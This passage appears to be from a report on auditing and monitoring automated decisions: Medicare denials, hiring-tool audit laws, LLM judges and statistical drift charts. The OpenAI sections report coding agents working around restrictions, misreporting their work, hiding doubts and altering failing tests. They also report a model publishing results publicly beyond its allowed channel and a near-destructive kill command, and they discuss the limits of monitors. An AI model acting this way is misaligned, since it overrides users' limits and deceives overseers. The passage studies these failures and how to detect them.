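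The error rate looks much higher when judged from appeals alone. An earlier review by the same office found that insurers overturned about 75 percent of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. Anyone who took this as the error rate would have overestimated it more than fivefold. The two reviews cover different years, and the 75 percent includes both payment and prior authorisation denials, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

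The sample also gives a rough estimate of how many wrong denials the insurers corrected. According to HHS OIG, in 2.8 percent of all prior authorisation denials, the request had met the rules and the insurer reversed the denial within three months, mostly because someone appealed. Dividing this by the 13.3 percent of denials that were wrong gives about 21 percent, so roughly four in five wrongly refused requests were still refused three months later. Both percentages have wide intervals, and some reversals may have come later. The insurers reversed every wrong prior authorisation denial in the sample that anyone had appealed, and most of the uncorrected errors were ones that nobody had appealed.

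Providers did somewhat better with unpaid bills, perhaps because they have staff to chase payment. Insurers reversed about 35 percent of the wrong payment denials within three months.

Reviewing the errors together also revealed some of their causes. Insurers wrongly denied many prior authorisation requests because they used their own clinical criteria, which were stricter than Medicare's. One insurer refused a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome a walker, estimated to cost $112, because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. In other cases, insurers asked for documents they already had and refused the request when the documents did not arrive. Staff mistakes and badly programmed systems caused most of the wrong payment denials.

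Reviewing a single file can expose a repeated error. One insurer's system chose the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network and the system refused a payment of $108. The insurer noticed only when HHS OIG asked for the file. It then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. But HHS OIG could not estimate how common each cause of error was across all denials, because the sample contained too few errors in each group.

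The office sampled only denials, so it could not find wrong approvals. The review was not blind, because reviewers knew the insurer had refused each request and the billing experts worked from the rule the insurer had cited. They also depended on records from insurers, which may have lacked relevant facts.

The inspector general's June 2026 report on skilled nursing facilities instead counted requests, denials and appeals at 19 companies covering 29.3 million people, about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). PALTmed is an association for professionals in post-acute and long-term care. With so many requests, chance has little effect on the totals, but counting denials doesn't show which of them were wrong.

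The counts help auditors decide where to look. The insurers refused 12 percent of requests overall, but the rate ranged from 0.4 percent at one company to 23 percent at another. HHS OIG found that they refused 40 percent of requests for people living in nursing homes and 11 percent for everyone else. Perhaps nursing home residents qualify for short-term skilled care less often, or perhaps insurers wrongly assume that they already get the care they need. A random sample with extra cases from this group could help test these explanations.

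The federal agency that runs Medicare checks samples of denials in its annual audits of insurers, but as of the 2022 review it did not use them to calculate a rate of wrong denials. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider focusing on services with a history of wrong denials, such as stays in rehabilitation facilities. The agency agreed to update its audit methods but did not say whether it would target particular services. If it does, it will also need to keep sampling other services to detect wrong denials there.

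### When reviewers disagree

An audit's error rate depends on the reviewers' judgement, and careful reviewers disagree. HHS OIG mainly double-checked apparent errors. If a physician thought the refused care was necessary, a panel of three discussed the case and had to reach consensus. Cases in which the physician thought the care was unnecessary normally ended there and counted as correct denials. The panel could therefore remove false alarms but had little chance to catch errors that the first physician had missed, so the 13.3 percent error rate is probably too low. A second billing expert independently reviewed some of the cases, but the methodology does not give a rate of agreement.

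Rechecking only the decisions a reviewer flagged can turn an overestimate of the error rate into an underestimate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors but wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct decisions. She flags 16 real errors and about 10 correct decisions, so the error rate appears to be 2.6 percent instead of 2 percent. If a perfect panel then examines only the cases she flagged, it removes the 10 false alarms and the estimate falls to 1.6 percent. To account for the 4 errors she missed, someone also has to recheck a random sample of the cases she passed. The same arithmetic applies when the first reviewer is a program.

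Agreement rates can be just as misleading when errors are rare. Suppose a second reviewer is equally good and judges all 1,000 cases independently. The two will agree on about 97 percent of them, which sounds excellent. But most of that agreement concerns decisions that were plainly correct, and when one of them flags a case, the other flags it only about half the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

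*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Each reviewer flags about 2.6 percent of the cases, so two reviewers would agree about 95 percent of the time by chance, and kappa is only about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. How often the reviewers agree on the flagged cases is therefore more informative than the 97 percent overall agreement, and an audit that reports only the overall figure is incomplete.

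Double review can also help estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose that after a panel has removed the false alarms, each reviewer has found 16 real errors, 13 of which both found. Since the second reviewer caught 13 of the first one's 16, her detection rate seems to be about 81 percent, and the estimated total is 16 × 16 / 13, or about 20. Together they found 19, so they missed about one. This assumes that an error one reviewer overlooks is no harder for the other to spot. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to spot, so the true total is higher than this estimate.

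Some disagreements persist because the standard is unclear, and adding reviewers won't resolve them. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not first had an x-ray. The physicians considered the scan necessary, and Medicare's rule generally doesn't require another test first. But Medicare officials told the inspector general that insurers may add their own criteria if these are based on evidence and don't contradict Medicare's. The inspector general's office could not determine whether officials would consider some of these refusals improper. It reported the ambiguity and recommended clearer guidance, which the agency agreed to issue. Forcing each such case into "right" or "wrong" would have hidden this useful finding.

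Disagreement among reviewers is a reason to publish how they reached their decisions and how often they differed. Replacing random sampling with appeals or automated review would not avoid this disagreement, because those methods require the same difficult judgements.

### Audits that laws require

Legislators use "audit" to mean several things. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish a functional audit, which checks whether a system still works as intended after release, from a compliance audit, which checks whether it meets laws and policies. A random review of decisions is a functional audit, while the audits that New York City and Illinois require are mostly about compliance.

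New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to AI and other software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The rule text in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* requires the auditor to calculate at least the selection rate and impact ratio for each group when a tool selects or classifies candidates. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out the groups, which are the race, ethnicity and sex categories that employers already use in federal reporting.

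*impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group*

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20 and 15 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. However, the law's core duties do not include reaching a particular ratio.

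An advantage of the ratio over complaints is that it can reveal a pattern no rejected applicant could see alone. But it doesn't show whether any individual decision was right, and an auditor could do everything the rule requires without reading any applications. A tool that picked applicants by lottery, for example, would score close to 1 however many good candidates it rejected.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. This could change the result, because a tool might produce balanced shortlists from which recruiters then mostly choose men. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the published audits are not a random sample of hiring tools. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports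 that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (August 2026) proposes testing whether a hiring decision would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another group. This counterfactual audit can identify particular cases that deserve a second look, and its results serve as evidence for a human reviewer, who still has to decide. All the paper's figures come from public datasets, so the audit's performance on an employer's own records is not yet known. The auditor also needs sensitive information about each applicant, which must never reach the program that does the scoring. A test for bias would miss a mistake that affects every group alike, such as a tool's failure to recognise a foreign degree.

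The city's enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the results in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. If all 17 were genuine and included the one the department found, the department caught at most about 6 percent of the problems. It had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

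The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint route by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools. Operators misdirected 75 percent of the test calls, which never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to enforce the law, but with so many calls misdirected, it could infer very little about employers' compliance from a lack of complaints. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. As DLA Piper describes the exercise, however, the state only checked how the city had reviewed employers' published audits, and no one made a fresh decision on an applicant's file.

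Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have comparable laws, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden.

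The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the Act's requirements on its framework and disclosures, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy of it, but may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. These conditions are stricter than those for a company's review of itself, but the company still sets part of the standard, because the auditor checks whether it followed a framework that it wrote.

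The Act does not require auditors to sample what the models produce. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a wrong drug dose given to one user falls far below that threshold. An auditor could still choose to randomly sample an agent's activity logs, because the Illinois General Assembly granted auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. The report must describe the auditor's methods, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor took such a sample.

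The Act leaves out random sampling, which is defensible for the disasters it is meant to prevent. If a model did something catastrophic once in 10 million runs, auditors would have to examine about 30 million runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, and by then the damage might be done. Checking the safeguards makes more sense, and random sampling can help there because safeguards involve frequent decisions. Auditors could randomly draw 1,000 of the alerts that a company's staff had dismissed as harmless and review each one afresh. If 20 were real problems, staff would have been wrong about roughly 2 percent of all the alerts they dismissed. An auditor who only confirmed that an alert procedure existed would miss this failure.

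## Automated review of every output

Before auditors can sample dismissed alerts, something has to raise the alerts. An automated reviewer can check every output and raise them, but its own mistakes determine how much work it creates for people and how many errors it misses.

### From output to verdict

An automated reviewer receives each of a system's outputs or, for an agent, a log of its actions, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. Fixed rules catch some errors, such as a refund larger than the purchase. For errors that no simple rule can define, a second model reads the output and scores how likely it is to be wrong. A person checks the outputs that score above a threshold and decides whether each one is an error. Engineers use these verdicts to adjust the rules, the threshold or the second model's instructions.

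Engineers who only learn whether flagged outputs were really wrong will tend to make the reviewer flag less and less, because they see its false alarms but not the errors it missed. As in an audit, people also need to check a random sample of the outputs that passed, or test the reviewer on planted errors.

The reviewer can check an output before or after it takes effect. Review beforehand can stop a wrong payment from leaving the bank, but it has to be quick, and every false alarm delays correct work. Review afterwards can't bring back a deleted database, but it can take longer and use the whole record of a task, and a false alarm wastes only the checker's time. An organisation can combine the two by holding the few actions that nobody can undo for review and checking the rest later.

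### Checking judges' drafts

The US Social Security Administration was using software to check human decisions by 2017. About 1,500 judges hear its disability benefit cases, and researchers have found wide disparities between them since the 1970s. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the agency's Insight program, which checks written decisions for roughly 30 kinds of quality problem.

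When a staff member clicks a button, Insight extracts the findings from the document, retrieves the claimant's data from the agency's case system, and applies both fixed rules and machine learning. For instance, if a decision cites a regulation that applies only at certain ages, the program can compare those ages with the claimant's date of birth. Hearing office staff use Insight on drafts, before a decision takes effect, while appeals staff use it on decisions that judges have already issued. Insight doesn't make decisions or propose remedies, and its interface includes a reminder to treat an alert only as a starting point.

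The program could work because the agency had already settled what a good decision was. The rules prescribe five steps in a fixed order, and judges' staff write from templates that follow those steps. The appeals office had also defined what it meant by quality: a decision had to get the facts right, follow proper procedure, rest on the evidence in the file and agree with the agency's policies. Few organisations that use chatbots have a standard this precise.

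The agency's internal studies linked Insight to better work, and most of the staff who answered a survey after trying it found its feedback accurate. But staff in the early trial had volunteered, so they may have been more careful or more enthusiastic than their colleagues. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy have been limited. A decision could also pass every check and still misjudge how ill the claimant is.

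### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a system produces one million outputs, of which 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are wrong. An automated reviewer detects 90 percent of the errors and mistakenly flags 1 percent of the correct outputs. It therefore flags 900 errors and 9,990 correct outputs. Although the reviewer classifies about 99 percent of all outputs correctly, only about 8 percent of the 10,890 outputs it flags are errors.

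Checking flagged outputs is still much better than searching at random. People can expect to find about 83 errors in 1,000 flagged outputs, compared with one in 1,000 randomly drawn outputs.

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but gives people more flagged outputs to check. The table compares three thresholds for the same reviewer, using invented rates and assuming that a person needs five minutes for each flagged output.

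| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Precision | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 38% | 133 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 908 |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 980 | 49,950 | 2% | 4,244 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches another 300 errors, at about two and a half hours of work each, while lowering it from medium to low catches only 80 more, at about 42 hours each. Spending 42 hours to catch a misspelt address would be absurd, but it would be well worth it to catch a fatal drug dose, so the right threshold depends on how much harm a missed error would do. The table also relies on the optimistic assumption that people check the fifty-thousandth file as carefully as the first.

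Measuring the detection rate is harder than measuring precision. At the medium threshold, 989,110 outputs pass and 100 of them are wrong, or about one in 10,000. People would have to check about 30,000 passed outputs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missed error. They can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from outputs that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as auditors do with risky cases.

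### Correcting the flagged rate

The reviewer flagged 1.089 percent of the outputs, which is almost eleven times the true error rate. If its detection and false alarm rates are known, simple algebra can correct this. The flagged outputs consist of detected errors and false alarms:

*flagged rate = detection rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)*

Solving for the true rate gives:

*true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)*

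In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It assumes that the reviewer is more likely to flag an error than a correct output, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the two probabilities are close.

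In practice, nobody knows the two rates exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both people and the AI reviewer have judged, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval for the true error rate. When errors are rare, that uncertainty can be larger than the error rate itself. Suppose people confirm that 10,000 outputs are correct and the reviewer flags 100 of them. Its false alarm rate is then 1 percent, with an interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 percent. With a false alarm rate of 0.8 percent, the formula gives a true error rate of about 0.3 percent, and with 1.2 percent it gives a negative number. Even with 10,000 outputs checked by people, the formula can't distinguish a nearly perfect system from one with three times as many errors as this one really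 has.

It may therefore be better to ignore the automated reviewer and have people check a random sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is so. If the reviewer is right about a share *q* of the errors and the same share of the correct outputs, and can read unlimited outputs, then with a large calibration sample its corrected estimate is more precise than a human sample of the same size only when the true rate lies within

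*½ ± √(½ − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))*

An automated reviewer that is right 90 percent of the time is worth using only if the true error rate is between about 17 and 83 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, the range is about 1 to 99 percent. For an error rate of 0.1 percent, the reviewer would have to be right about 99.9 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human checks alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

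The formula also assumes that the reviewer's two rates are the same in live use as in the calibration sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured GPT-5.4's rates on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers and used them to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The measured false alarm rate was 3 out of 94, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 9 percent.

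### Combining machine labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use an imperfect reviewer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the machine's verdict on every output and use a small random human sample to measure how far off the machine is:

*estimated error rate = share of all outputs flagged + (share of the sample that people judge wrong − share of the sample flagged)*

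Suppose a model flags 22 percent of a million outputs as errors. People check 500 of the outputs at random and find errors in 90, or 18 percent. The model flagged 101 of the same 500, or 20.2 percent, which is 2.2 percentage points too many. Subtracting 2.2 from 22 gives an estimated error rate of 19.8 percent. The human check alone would have given 18 percent, but the sample probably contained too few errors by chance, since the model flagged a smaller share of it than of the full million.

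The method also narrows the interval from ±3.4 points with the human sample alone to ±2.1 points. Without the model, people would have had to check almost 1,300 outputs to be this precise. As long as people check a random sample of the outputs in question, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, though a worse model widens the interval.

Applying this method to rare errors can make the estimate less precise. In the example with 1,000 errors in a million, false alarms would make the interval about three times as wide as it would be without the machine's verdicts. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the verdicts by a weight that depends on how informative they are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. For the rare errors, the best weight would be about 0.08, so the machine's verdicts would have little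 effect on the estimate.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that machine review reduces the number of human checks needed by roughly R², the share of the variation in people's verdicts that the machine's verdicts explain. For the rare errors, R² is only about 7 percent, so the machine would reduce 1,000 human checks to about 930. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof that no correction method can save more than half of the human checks when the machine is no better than the system it checks.

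Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan–Gladen formula fail in different circumstances. Lee and colleagues show that if an organisation reuses last year's human sample but its system now makes more errors, prediction-powered inference gives a biased answer. They show that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works in this case if the reviewer's detection and false alarm rates haven't changed. A fresh random sample avoids the problem but takes more human time.

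### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI uses automated review on the AI agents that write code for its own staff. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026), a news article written with some help from AI, summarises the company's account of the first five months. After an agent finishes, the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the full record, including the user's instructions, the agent's written reasoning and the commands it ran. Within 30 minutes the monitor assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts safety and security staff to anything suspicious. It can't yet block an action, but OpenAI plans to add that ability.

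The monitor reviewed tens of millions of these records. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Staff deliberately testing the agents caused many of these alerts. The most common problems, each in less than 1 percent of traffic, were agents working around restrictions, misreporting what they had done, or hiding their doubts from the user. Less often, agents manipulated the checks on their work, for example by altering a test that their code had failed.

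These numbers mean the monitor raised very few false alarms at this level. Even if all 1,000 moderate alerts were false, that would be at most one false alarm per 10,000 records, while a 1 percent false alarm rate would have produced at least 100,000 false alarms. But a monitor that flags very little will also have a low false alarm rate, so the low rate isn't evidence that this one catches most problems.

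The evidence on detection is weaker. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, plus others that would probably have gone unnoticed. But employees report what they can see, so the cases they reported were probably among the easiest to detect. OpenAI also had an agent try to sabotage its code covertly, and the monitor performed perfectly, though the company considers the test unrealistically simple in many ways. OpenAI admits it can't yet say confidently how many real problems the monitor misses.

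Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic went unmonitored. In tens of millions of records, that could still be thousands of sessions, mostly on custom or local setups, where agents may make different errors. The monitor also depends on reading the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI has since reported that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to read.

### From single actions to whole sequences

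OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a change in what the company monitors. The company had given staff limited access to a model that can work on a problem for very long periods, and the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, the model was supposed to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it also submitted them to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and used the results, so even a review within 30 minutes might have come too late.

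OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards. Many existing controls judged one action at a time, but steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would have approved. A new monitor follows the whole sequence as it develops. If the model seems to be breaching a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

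Another reason to judge sequences as a whole is that false alarms accumulate when a monitor checks each step separately. Suppose a session has 200 steps and the monitor has a false alarm rate of 1 percent per step. If the false alarms are independent, about 87 percent of faultless sessions will trigger at least one.

To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It published no counts, so outsiders can't calculate a detection rate. The comparison was also inexact, because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour and OpenAI could not reconstruct the situations perfectly.

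The severity ratings are debatable too. One of the misses rated minor was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, and it failed only because it timed out. A colleague running a long calculation there might have rated it as more serious.

A replay also includes only failures that somebody has already found, so it can show that the monitor would catch known problems if they happened again, but not how well it would handle new ones. OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt people less often, so it faces the same choice of threshold as in the table above.

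### Flags that reach nobody

Detecting an error helps only if the warning leads to a correction. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found a failure of this kind while testing an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They generated test conversations with the agent, and people read the full transcripts. A language model scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed.

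In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, which included the first batch, it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed. Yet the scoring model had often described such problems in its notes. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 were about the customer's cart or order confirmation. The scoring system had no category for these faults, so 113 of the 114 notes ended up under brand voice. The scores had no effect on the gate anyway, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule.

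This was one company's badly connected system, so its results are a poor guide to how well language models detect errors in general. But they show why organisations should test the whole path from output to human reader, not only the model. The correction formula can't repair such a failure afterwards, because if a gate never flags any answer, its detection rate and false alarm rate are both zero, and the formula divides zero by zero.

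Many of the missed errors could be seen only by comparing several messages. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer that scores only the final reply can't see the danger, because it has to compare the customer's message with what is already in the cart.

### Models that grade their own work

Organisations can have a model check its own outputs, but it may favour them. This bias is difficult to measure because the model's own answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's score for its own answer with a trusted judgement of the same answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a model prefers its own wrong answer more often than an equally poor one from a similarly capable model. Without that comparison, confusion over a hard question can look like bias.

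Results so far conflict on how much a model's bias toward its own output depends on knowing who produced it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside models ranked them. Showing the judges which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8 percent. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not influence the scores. The self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

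One possible explanation is that a model rereads its own text with the same knowledge and gaps it had when writing it. Hiding the author's name would stop the name from influencing the review, but the gaps would remain. A related model may have similar gaps. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which models favoured answers from other models in the same family, including one study that adjusted for answer quality.

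### Different models with the same blind spots

A reviewer from another company avoids self-grading, but the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured in 2025 also appear in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would.

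A standard formula converts the correlation into an effective number of independent reviewers:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)*

For these three models, it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Correlation can greatly reduce the number of errors that an additional reviewer catches. Suppose a second reviewer that also detects 90 percent of errors rechecks the million outputs from the earlier example. It would catch 90 of the 100 errors that the first reviewer missed if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but only about 40 if their misses had a correlation of 0.56.

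Larger panels don't help much. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on questions about how one sentence relates to another and found that their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while nine equally accurate independent reviewers who all agreed would almost always have been right. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings, since the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which those people disagreed.

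Using a different type of automated reviewer may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a different kind of automated judge. People's errors seem to be less correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three language models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

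Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more independent but can make the panel less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of much smaller ones. A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to about 3.8 independent reviewers, but its majority vote was right in 91.5 percent of the 400 cases, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel was right in 71.3 percent of cases and the three leading models in 68.0 percent.

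A panel of models may be more useful for finding disagreements than for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. If the best model was on the panel, some other model had the right answer to about 83 percent of the questions the best model got wrong. Sending every disagreement to a person would expose most of the best model's errors, but also produce a false alarm whenever a weaker model disagreed with a correct answer.

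## Watching a live system for changes in its error rate

Statistical monitoring tracks an aggregate measure, such as the daily share of wrong outputs, and looks for changes in it, whereas auditors and automated reviewers judge outputs one at a time. Monitoring doesn't identify which outputs are wrong, but if it shows that a system got worse last Tuesday, engineers can look for what changed that day. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing in general this way, as continuous monitoring of whether a system stays within set limits.

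### From a daily figure to an alarm

An institution first chooses what to measure. The most direct measure is the error rate in a small random sample that people review every day. Measures that take less work include the share of outputs that an automated reviewer flags, the number of complaints, the share of applications the system approves, and how often staff override it. These can change for reasons unrelated to errors. For example, the approval rate will fall if weaker applicants start to apply.

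The institution then sets a baseline from a period when the system worked normally. The period should include weekends and other regular variations, or the monitor may raise a false alarm every Monday.

The simplest test for change is a fixed threshold, such as an alarm whenever the daily error rate passes 4 percent. Its weakness is that it treats each day separately, so ten slightly bad days in a row count for no more than one. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from day to day:

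*S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − target − slack)*

Here *x(t)* is the error rate on day *t*, the target is the normal rate, and the slack is a small excess the institution is willing to ignore. *S* starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a run of good days can't build up a negative total that would hide a later run of bad ones. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a chosen limit.

Suppose the target is 2.0 percent, the slack is 0.5 percentage points and the limit is 2.0. On a normal day, the formula subtracts 0.5 and *S* stays at zero. If the error rate then rises to 3.5 percent and stays there, each day adds 3.5 − 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.0 to *S*. *S* equals the limit on the second day and exceeds it on the third, which triggers the alarm. An alarm with a fixed threshold of 4 percent would never go off at this error rate.

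Investigators should first check whether the measurement itself has changed, since a stricter new reviewer can raise the measured error rate without any change in the system. They can then compare the date of the change with the dates of software updates, new forms or new groups of users. The last day on which the chart shows *S* at zero is a rough estimate of when the problem began.

The overall error rate can hide a serious local problem. Suppose one hospital supplies 5 percent of a system's cases, and the error rate there jumps from 2 to 12 percent. The overall rate rises by only 0.5 points, to 2.5 percent. In the example, the slack absorbs that increase, and *S* stays at zero. A separate chart for each hospital would reveal the problem quickly, but more charts also produce more false alarms.

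### Speed against false alarms

The example assumed that the institution knew each day's error rate exactly. Suppose instead that people check 200 random outputs a day. At an error rate of 2 percent, they will find four errors on average, but may easily find one or seven by luck. If errors occur independently, the chart will raise a false alarm about once every six weeks. After a real rise to 3.5 percent, the chart will take about three days on average to raise an alarm.

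Doubling the limit to 4.0 reduces false alarms to one every nine or ten months but increases the average delay to about five days. If the system produces 100,000 outputs a day, the rise in the error rate adds 1,500 errors daily, so the higher limit lets through about 3,000 more before the alarm. As with an automated reviewer's threshold, the right choice depends on how much harm those errors would do.

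Because the sample is so small, chance would sometimes push the measured rate above 4 percent, so the fixed threshold would fire after all. It would also fire about once every seven weeks when nothing was wrong. Raising the threshold to 5 percent would cut false alarms to about one every 13 months, but detecting the rise would then take about 11 days, twice as long as with the chart with the higher limit.

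Large institutions rarely watch only one number. If they run 100 independent charts and each gives a false alarm every nine or ten months, staff would have to investigate a false alarm about every three days. The institution can raise the alarm limits and accept slower detection, or check more outputs each day, which reduces random variation in the measured error rate but costs more.

### When the truth arrives late or never

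A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. A chart based on defaults would raise an alarm a year and three days after the system got worse. Institutions that can't wait, or that never learn the outcome, have to rely on indirect signs of error.

One of these is input drift, a change in the cases that reach the system. A common measure, the population stability index, compares the shares of different groups before and now:

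*PSI = sum over all groups of (share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)*

The result is zero if nothing has changed. If the share of self-employed applicants doubles from 10 to 20 percent, it is about 0.08.

Input drift doesn't always raise the error rate. If the lender's system gets 2 percent of decisions wrong for both self-employed applicants and employees, its error rate will stay at 2 percent whatever the mix. If it gets 6 percent wrong for the self-employed and 2 percent for employees, the overall rate will rise from 2.4 to 2.8 percent. The index is 0.08 in both cases, so it can't show whether the drift affects the error rate.

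Errors can also increase without input drift. Suppose a government raises the income limit for a benefit on 1 January, and nobody updates the program that decides claims. The applications look the same as in December, but the program now refuses people who qualify. Statisticians call this concept drift, because the relation between the inputs and the right answer has changed. A software fault can also increase errors by changing the outputs while the inputs stay the same.

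Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, and a drop in average confidence can be a warning. If the scores are calibrated, so that outputs with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time, they also give an estimate of accuracy:

*estimated error rate = 1 − average confidence*

An average confidence of 98 percent implies an error rate of 2 percent, so a fall to 96.5 percent implies a rise to 3.5 percent. But the change that causes the errors may also make the scores unreliable. The benefits program's confidence scores would be the same in January as in December, because it has no information about the new limit. People therefore need to check the scores against correct answers from time to time, even if only on a small sample.

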